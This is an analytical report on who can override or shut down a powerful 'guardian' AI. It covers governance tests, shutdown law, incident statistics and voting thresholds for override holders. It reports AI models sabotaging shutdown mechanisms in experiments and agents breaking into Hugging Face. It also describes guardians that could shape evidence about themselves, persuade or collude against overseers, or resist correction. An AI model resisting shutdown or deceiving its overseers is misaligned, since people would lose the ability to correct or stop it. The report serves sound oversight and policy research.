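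The theorem does not show that the guardian would succeed in preventing the press, or that real AI systems meet its conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks whether the argument makes shutdown catastrophically difficult. The theorem also does not rule out an agent that has no preference between any outcome where the button is pressed and any outcome where it is not. Such an agent has no reason to interfere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours designs with gaps like this in their preferences. A person might have no preference between two very different jobs, and still have none after one employer offers slightly more money. An agent with a similar gap would not accept even a small loss to keep the button unpressed.

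The same paper requires a solution in which the agent shuts down safely when somebody activates the shutdown mechanism, neither blocks nor forces its activation, and still pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because a guardian that did nothing would be easy to stop but would leave the river undefended.

### Why the checks fail together

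Even if a guardian accepts shutdown, people must be able to tell when to order it. Rost examines this problem with six tests for proposals to give an artificial system a role in government. He applies them to a single superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, and assumes that it is at least trying to fulfil that mandate. Four of the tests reveal structural failures, meaning ones that would persist however people built the system.

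| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the authority justify its power to the people it governs? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
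| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

The subsidiarity failure would gradually turn a limited guardian into a general government. Communities might see how well it guards borders and vote to put it in charge of policing, then the courts. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. The mandate would also be vague, and a system good at finding connections could link almost anything to security. Without an override, nobody could reverse this expansion.

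Rost's most important claim is that checks which work independently in human institutions would fail together under a superintelligent authority. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators with staff economists can still see whether it met its inflation target, question its governors and appoint new ones. With a superintelligent authority, people could not follow its explanations, evaluate its answers or know when to penalize it, because all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves.

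Much of the protection from having several checks could be lost if they all rely on the same ability. Three checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if all three rely on a single ability that fails one time in ten. The same kind of loss can occur in the off-switch game, where a holder who judges the guardian solely by evidence the guardian supplies may approve all its actions, good and bad. Deferring to that holder is then worth 2, the same as the guardian achieves alone.

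Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a defender of AI rule could object that an AI ruler was bound to fail them. Adelstein argues that on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than whether people had a say in them. Rost replies that his tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that judging an authority by its results also requires an independent way to notice bad ones. The second reply is strong because a guardian that controlled all the evidence about its own performance would look successful even if it wasn't.

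The danger depends largely on how much more capable the guardian is than its overseers. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. A guardian that enforced a short list of rules might never need the second kind. Rost suggests restricting systems that do use it to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Outsiders can see whether a river still flows to the community that owns it, but a pathogen risk is harder to check. The framework could therefore favour rules for which outsiders can verify a breach, and require extra evidence for the rest.

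### Would several guardians be safer?

Rost assumes a single system but acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another, and suggests that any workable proposal would need this. Adelstein similarly proposes that governments could prevent power grabs by requiring leading AI models from different companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators look for collusion.

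Requiring three guardians to agree before sealing a laboratory would protect it from a fault in one of them, but much less from a fault they all shared. If they learned from the same data or read the same sensors, they could all mistake a vaccine for a weapon. They might also learn to cooperate against the people they were meant to protect.

Several guardians could also disagree. If one wants to stop the eight communities at the river and another does not, they might fight, or neither might act. A majority vote among them would settle the disagreement, but people would be no more able to contest the majority's decision than a single guardian's. Having several guardians would reduce the danger that one broken machine ruins everything, but humans would still have no power over them if they were all wrong.

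### A mandate that expires

A time limit is a compromise between a guardian that nobody can stop and one that somebody can halt at any moment. In Homer's story, the crew untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens. The communities could likewise give the guardian a five-year mandate that nobody could interrupt, after which its authority would end unless they renewed it. The eight could not buy a suspension in the second year, but the communities could let the mandate lapse if the guardian proved to be a mistake.

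In emergencies, Rome appointed dictators with sweeping powers but limited their terms to six months and required them to preserve the existing constitution. In the classic case, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. According to Rost, the system worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over everybody else, the community expected him to step down, and he would face consequences if he refused. Where such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to grow and persist.

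A guardian might have a much larger advantage and no reputation among neighbours to protect. Its authority therefore has to expire without its cooperation. For example, the locks and vehicles it controls could stop accepting its commands on the final day unless the communities reauthorized it. Goertzel's AI Nanny was also meant to be temporary, but its retirement would have depended on its own goals, so it might never have retired if those goals were wrong.

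Expiry is also slow. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any point in a ten-year mandate, the communities wait five years on average for the mandate to end. That may be tolerable for some outdated rules, but it is too long for a laboratory with 24 hours to save its vaccine. Shorter mandates reduce the wait but create more chances to bargain over renewal. If renewal requires the consent of the eight communities at the river, they can refuse it until their neighbour gives up the water. As with a general pause, carrying out that threat would also leave the eight unprotected from one another. If a mandate lapsed within days unless holders extended it, such bargaining would be almost continuous.

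The vote to renew could also become a formality. After ten years of protection, the communities might have disbanded their own forces and lost the people who knew how to patrol a border, so ending the mandate would seem more dangerous than continuing it. Rost warns that a far more capable system could also shape the measures people use to judge it. To keep a real choice about renewal, the communities would have to gather some of their own evidence about the guardian's work and maintain another way to keep the peace, even when the guardian seemed to make it unnecessary.

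## Who can order an AI system stopped today?

Governments have begun to decide who may stop ordinary AI systems, though nobody has yet had to decide this for a guardian AI. Of the forty AI laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. When the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026, it relied on export controls, because no American law on AI gave it the power.

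### What the forty instruments require

Perez counted a requirement if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, made a private party carry out a halt, or made a developer build in a way to halt the system. The seven instruments that qualified are the EU's AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese regulations, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Some of the laws in his survey had not yet taken effect.

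Four of the seven control a service or the right to use it. In China, for example, regulators may suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content. Suspending a chatbot's service is almost the same as switching it off. A suspension would do little to stop a guardian, because its vehicles would keep patrolling even if every resident lost access to the system.

Only three laws provide a way to stop a system in operation:

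| Law | Who may stop the system | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organization using it, or the person assigned to oversee it | When the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, by requiring an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
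| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, or a state agency that requires a suspension | After a serious incident |

The South Korean power comes closest to an emergency override, but a company with good cause may refuse to comply. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it. Each agency head could leave the decision to somebody else. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national scheme because it gives companies duties and gives the state a separate power that it can use without waiting for a company to fail. However, both the duties and the power apply only after a serious incident has occurred.

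The survey understates what governments can do, because Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. In Texas, for instance, officials must suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorization if the vehicle is not safe to operate. Such powers work because a regulator already oversees the roads. A guardian that sealed laboratories, blocked convoys and protected rivers would fall under many regulators, with none clearly in charge of it.

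As of July 2026, many countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and India, had no binding AI statute. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for showing powerful models to the government before release, and stated that the scheme did not authorize mandatory licensing. California's AI Transparency Act applies to the right to use a system but not to the system itself. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold models in some circumstances, but Perez found no provision in them for halting a model that is already running.

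### Why Europe's stop button is in private hands

The EU AI Act treats AI systems much like other potentially dangerous products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build a high-risk system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The deployer, the organization using the system, assigns the overseer, and no public authority has any power over the button. The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

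Public authorities control whether the product may stay on the market. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within up to fifteen working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Authorities can also demand measures against a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. A recall legally includes disabling a system's use, so these powers can eventually apply to a system in operation. But a deadline of fifteen working days, or three weeks, would be too late for the laboratory in case A, which has 24 hours.

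The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and often underlie other companies' products. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice commits companies to take similar steps themselves when a model's risks are unacceptable, but each company decides whether they are.

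There is a sensible reason to give the deployer the power to stop a system. A hospital knows which of its patients depend on the system, and its staff can act before an outside official has read the first report. But the deployer may also gain the most from keeping the system running. If the founders operated the guardian on the federation's behalf, a similar law would give them the power to stop it, and a community that the guardian had wronged could only ask them to do so.

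The overseer may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. Perez summarizes research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems even when those systems are wrong, and that their attention fades when they monitor a system that rarely requires them to act. A guardian that worked well for years would make both problems worse.

### A shutdown under export law

In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on June 9 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

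On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. The government eased its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter.

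The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards to justify the order, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the directive. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Because the government withheld its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the stop was wrongful.

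An export law was a poor fit for the problem because it controls who may receive a technology, and an American could use the workaround as easily as a foreigner could. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the alleged danger would have remained for every American user. The order was selective on paper and became a general shutdown only because the company could not apply it selectively. The same could happen with a guardian. If its designers gave nobody the technical means to lift protection from one community alone, a holder who tried to do so would have to expose everyone.

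The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* that the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Without one, the company could not know what would satisfy the government, and the government could keep asking for more. But Perez gives the restart some credit because access returned in stages after a technical fix.

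The government may not have needed an order. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the request was backed only by voluntary agreements. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose access to its own market within hours. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much that influenced the decision, but this is how Pettit's unused power would work.

The episode also shows that an override can come from outside the rules that govern a system. Even if the twelve communities wrote a careful procedure for pausing their guardian, a founder with the computers on its territory could still use its own export law to halt the guardian. To prevent this, the framework would have to explicitly rule out such a halt, and the founder's officials would have to comply.

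### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that would explicitly give the federal government power to stop AI systems. Lieu also complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law in June, as MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reported.

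The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their systems. An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The list includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system concealing its abilities or actions from monitors, unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control.
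2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can range from suspending particular accounts to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model and its records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify this.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
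5. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not respond, the answer is no.
6. The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it does so within 60 days of the order.

Defying a stop order under the US AI Kill Switch Act could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers. The government could therefore order a stop, but would depend on the company to carry it out.

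Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, because a company could otherwise keep an out-of-control system running for another week by filing a petition. But the official who issued the order also hears the first appeal, and can reject the appeal by doing nothing. The bill also sets no deadline for the court, no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting the system. A shutdown could therefore last until the Secretary reconsidered or a court intervened. The Secretary must report the incident to Congress, but the order would not lapse if Congress objected.

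Only the company can petition or go to court under these provisions. Its users get a notice, if practicable. This may be tolerable when users can switch to a competitor's chatbot, but a community whose only protection was a guardian would have far more at stake than the company that ran it. If the federation copied the bill, the community at the river could receive a notice that its protection had ended and have no right to contest the decision.

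The bill also requires an incident to have happened outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because it began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could then act before anybody died, but they could also stop a company based on a prediction. In case A, requiring a prior incident would protect the vaccine from a nervous official but would do nothing about a leak until it had occurred.

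Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name an official and list qualifying incidents, so their objection applies best to its vaguer parts, such as its definition of loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An official looking for a reason to act could read that definition broadly.

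CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would themselves threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted messages but gave officials a built-in way to read them. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* goes further. Anyone who stole a company's kill switch could indeed cut off the AI that a hospital or power grid relied on. The bill directs officials to consider disruption to infrastructure and the use of backup systems when they write the detailed rules. Backups would limit the damage from a stolen switch, but only if somebody had built them and kept them working.

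As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. The government therefore still had no dedicated power of this kind five months after the export directive. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted to pass the bill before the current Congress ended. Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if they won.

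### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also examined what happens when AI systems cause harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the remaining 1,400. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

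In 972 of the other 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the remaining 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

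In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release after it produced racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. A built-in cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, was the least common way for a system to be stopped.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 incidents. In 340 of them, more than a quarter of all the incidents, somebody had the means and the authority but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

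The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision:

| Type of system | Incidents in which something stopped it | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 32% | 5 | 30 |

A guardian belongs in the bottom row, but that row is weak evidence that engineering matters more than law, because it is small and half of its 30 technical gaps involve vehicles. In one of Perez's examples, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky. The car had brakes but no reliable way to detect in time that it needed them. The corresponding gap for a guardian would be a lack of independent evidence that it was making a mistake, and a better switch would not provide that evidence.

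The 80% figure also needs care because the database records things that went wrong, so it will miss many systems that people stopped before any harm occurred. Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop, and sometimes there was nothing left to interrupt. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one knocking over a small child, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

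His division between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%, and he has no agreement figure for the finer split between law and technology. He also classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. If the main obstacle is instead that such content is hard to screen reliably, many of those cases belong under missing technology. The two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

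In the study, Perez found only two incidents in which a machine resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the operators of the chatbot Grok struggled to correct it after it began inserting political claims into unrelated answers. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often a powerful guardian would resist.

### Why stopping one part may not be enough

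People can carry out a legal order to stop an AI system without the model's cooperation. Perez distinguishes an AI model from the software that runs it. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces only a request, and a program with access to an account sends the email. People can therefore stop the system by cancelling the program's passwords and digital keys, closing its account or cutting its connection. They can also leave the system running but take away some of its tools, or enforce a stop through the chips it runs on.

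Different parties usually control these points. The developer may control the model, another company the program, a cloud provider the computers, and many others the accounts and services the system uses. An order from a court or agency with authority over one of them may not affect the rest. In the July break-in, Hugging Face cut off the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. It had no control over the agents, which belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its agents.

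Copies cause a similar problem. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a photo company, Everalbum, to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the ability it had built from them. A company can copy a model quickly, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that every copy is gone, so the Commission had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement.

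Suppose the founders lawfully shut down the guardian's main computers. Enforcement will continue if another community holds a working copy and the locks and vehicles accept its commands. If the locks and vehicles accept commands only from the main computers, the founders can stop all enforcement, even if the framework gives that power to somebody else. So the communities have to decide who controls the main computers, the copies, and the locks and vehicles, as well as who can sign a valid order.

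Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every point where a halt is possible, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure. Having several stopping points would help if one failed or the guardian blocked it, but it would also give more parties an unofficial override. A cloud provider that could cut off the guardian could sell that power or threaten to use it, whether or not the framework mentioned it. One precaution would be to require an order from the lawful override holder before anyone used a stopping point, and to have the other communities monitor the companies that control these points.

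Instructing the guardian to obey such orders would not be enough. Perez describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank a user's requests. The situations were artificial, so the results do not show how often models resist in ordinary use. In a set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted in about 16% of cases.

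Perez also recounts the opposite failure, in which an AI agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. When he told the agent to shut down, it did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A guardian that obeyed every order to stop would be just as easy to take over, so the controls outside it would have to check that an order came from the person who lawfully holds the power to stop it.

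## How many holders must agree, and what happens if they do not act?

A federation can split the lawful power to override a guardian AI among several holders and set a threshold, written *k* of *n*, so that at least *k* of the *n* holders must agree before an override takes effect. If five of nine must agree, someone who steals one key or bribes one holder cannot stop the guardian, but such a threshold will also block some good overrides.

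### Two kinds of error

Suppose nine holders vote on whether to stop the guardian. Each judges correctly 90% of the time, and one holder's mistake makes no other holder's mistake more likely. The chance that exactly *j* of the nine are wrong is then given by the binomial formula:

P(*j* wrong) = C(9, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ

C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* holders out of nine, which is 36 when *j* is 2. If the guardian is acting properly, a wrongful stop takes at least *k* mistaken votes. If it is acting wrongly, a missed stop takes at least 10 − *k* mistakes, because that many leave fewer than *k* votes to stop it. Adding up the formula for each case gives these results:

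| Holders who must agree | Wrongful stop, if the guardian is acting properly | Missed stop, if it is acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.3% | Under 0.00001% |
| 2 of 9 | 22.5% | Under 0.00001% |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | Under 0.00001% | 61.3% |

Each step down the table reduces wrongful stops but increases missed ones. Five of nine seems the natural choice, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports it. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when both situations are equally likely, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as more independent voters join. When each holder errs 10% of the time, a majority vote among three errs 2.8% of the time, and one among nine errs 0.09%.

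The two situations are unlikely to be equally common, however, and the two errors may do very different amounts of harm. Let *q* be the chance that the guardian is acting wrongly when somebody challenges an order. The expected loss from a threshold is:

*q* × (chance of a missed stop) × (cost of a missed stop) + (1 − *q*) × (chance of a wrongful stop) × (cost of a wrongful stop)

Suppose the guardian is wrong in one challenged order out of a hundred, and that stopping it when it is right does as much harm as failing to stop it when it is wrong. The expected loss is then 0.089% of that harm if five of the nine holders must agree to stop it, 0.015% if six must agree, and 0.053% if seven must. Six is better than five because the guardian is rarely wrong, so the chance that it was acting wrongly is only about 8% after a vote of five to four to stop it, compared with 88% after six to three.

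The best threshold moves to seven if a wrongful stop is a hundred times as harmful as a missed one, and to five if the reverse is true. It moves so little because a vote from a holder this reliable is strong evidence, so it takes an 81-fold change in the balance of harms and likelihoods to shift the threshold by one.

If each holder were right only 60% of the time, there would still be a 72% chance that the guardian was acting properly even if all nine voted to stop it. No voting threshold would then make the override worth using, unless failing to stop a guardian that was acting improperly did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as stopping one that was acting properly.

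These calculations also assume that holders vote for what they believe. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) summarizes work by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showing that jurors often have reason not to, and that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Requiring all nine holders to agree to an override could likewise make a mistaken override more likely. A holder's vote would matter only if the other eight had voted to stop. Eight sincere votes would be overwhelming evidence, so she might add hers even if she had found nothing wrong with the order. But if the others reasoned the same way, their votes would be much weaker evidence than she thought. If five of nine votes were enough, hers would matter only when the others were split four to four, so she would have more reason to rely on her own judgement.

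### When all nine fail together

Nine holders can do far better than one only if their mistakes are largely independent. Suppose that in 5% of the cases where the guardian is acting wrongly, a single event deceives or captures all nine holders, which is called a common-cause failure. They might all trust the same false sensor readings, or soldiers might seize the building where they meet. The chance of a missed stop is then 5% plus 95% of the figure in the table, which comes to 5.1% if five of the nine must agree and 10% if seven must. Lowering the threshold from five to one would reduce missed stops by less than a tenth of a percentage point but raise wrongful stops from 0.09% to 61%. Adding more holders would not help either if the same event reached them too.

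Errors can also coincide without being identical. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between openly available AI models from different families to calculate how often a majority vote would be wrong with an unlimited number of agents, each right 80% of the time. Across most of the range of correlations, the majority would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, which is 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate. If the errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right, by Condorcet's theorem. People might err more independently than language models do, but perhaps not if each of them consulted an AI adviser before voting.

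The correlation between holders' judgments can depend on which answer is right. This is especially worrying if the guardian hides its misconduct. The holders might disagree in a healthy way about its ordinary orders, where it has nothing to hide, and then all miss the order that involves misconduct. A good record in routine cases would not reveal this problem.

A federation can do more by limiting how many holders one event can reach. If the limit is four of nine, a threshold of five means that those four cannot stop the guardian by themselves and the other five can stop it without them. In general, if one event can reach *m* of *n* holders, the threshold must be more than *m* and no more than *n* − *m*. With nine holders, this is possible only if *m* is four or fewer.

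Even then, if an event silenced four holders, the other five would all have to judge correctly to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is only 59%. A threshold of three would raise the chance of reaching it to 99%, but four captured holders could then stop the guardian whenever they liked.

### Could the guardian talk them out of it?

A guardian could make the same case to every holder at once, so persuasion by the guardian is itself a common-cause failure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN in September 2026 that he did not expect kill switches to work in the long run. Business Today quoted him as saying that a superintelligent system will be "able to persuade the people in charge of the switch" to leave it alone.

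Hinton was predicting what a system much more capable than people could do, but there is also good evidence about current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

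The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, and received pay for about eight hours of research. The AI still won:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
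| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity.

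The study supports the view that the guardian might argue its case better than any human critic. It does not show that an AI could talk nine trained officials into ignoring a disaster. The participants were volunteers from an online platform with little at stake, they heard from only one side, and the persuader was a stranger. A 13-point shift in an opinion about policy also falls short of a changed vote by someone with a legal duty and a team of experts.

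Choosing holders from different backgrounds might offer little defence. The AI's lead held on all ten policy issues and in 45 of 49 groups of participants defined by politics, personality and other traits. The holders also could not count on noticing a lie, because the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt that their partner had made things up.

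Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it could produce, about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When they limited it to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A federation could similarly restrict the guardian to short written submissions and give the other side equal space. The guardian would still be about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so the holders would need another source of facts. Perez proposes a legally enforceable right for public authorities and independent evaluators to obtain the evidence on which a stop depends.

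The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This helps little in the laboratory case, where the holders have to vote within 24 hours. It might matter more for a decision that comes up every few years, but a guardian would talk with its holders many times in between, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

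### Why not require everyone to agree?

Requiring more people to agree protects those who would otherwise be outvoted. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock explain the choice of a voting rule as a balance between two costs. External costs are those a person expects to suffer from the actions of people they do not directly control. Decision-making costs are those of taking part in the decision, such as time spent bargaining.

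At the river, if eight of the twelve communities can suspend the guardian's order, they can do so even when it harms the neighbour. If all twelve had to agree, the neighbour could refuse, and no community would be subject to an override it had not accepted. But each additional signature is harder to get. An organizer who needs only eight can turn to another community when one makes an unreasonable demand. When all twelve must sign, the organizer has no alternative, so any community can demand concessions in return for its signature.

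Buchanan and Tullock point out that dictatorship has the lowest decision-making costs, because a single person has nobody to bargain with. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. At that point, the benefit of requiring one more person's agreement equals the extra cost of obtaining it. The best rule will differ between kinds of decision, because outsiders have more to lose from some decisions and agreement takes longer on others.

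A rule requiring unanimity lets one person block action, as a recent case in the US Senate shows. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring kill switches for AI through a procedure that needs unanimous consent. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it with a single objection. Paul wanted Congress to gather more facts before writing rules that would affect the whole economy. His reason may have been good, but a senator with a bad reason could have blocked the bill in the same way.

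Getting holders to agree also takes time, and some may be unavailable when a decision is needed. Suppose each of the nine holders in the earlier example, who are each right 90% of the time, has a one-in-five chance of being out of reach on the night the guardian seals the laboratory. If the seal is a mistake, the chance that any given holder answers and votes to lift it falls to 72%. The chance of a missed stop then rises from 0.09% to 7.6% if five votes are required, and from 5.3% to 48% if seven are required.

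In Buchanan and Tullock's account, unanimity protects everyone from harm that the group might do by acting. That account needs adjusting here because a blocked override leaves the guardian's order in force. If the holders cannot agree, the laboratory loses its vaccine. Requiring all twelve signatures would protect communities from the override holders but leave them exposed to the guardian.

### Silence as a vote

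The absent holders in the example above did so much damage because the guardian continued by default unless enough people stopped it. A holder who was asleep had in effect voted for the seal. A renewal requirement reverses this default, so that the guardian's authority lapses unless enough holders extend it and absence counts toward stopping it.

If five of the same nine holders had to sign an extension, and each again had a one-in-five chance of being out of reach, a properly behaving guardian would lapse 7.6% of the time. A guardian acting wrongly would almost never get an extension. Absences do equal harm under either default, causing missed stops under one and wrongful stops under the other. A federation might accept wrongful stops in place of missed ones if it feared its guardian more than its neighbours, but probably not if it were surrounded by hostile armies.

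A renewal requirement could be built into the chips that run the AI. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, describes a system in which every chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. A guardian that controlled the network might block an ordinary stop order from reaching the machines, but if it blocked these messages, it would shut itself down.

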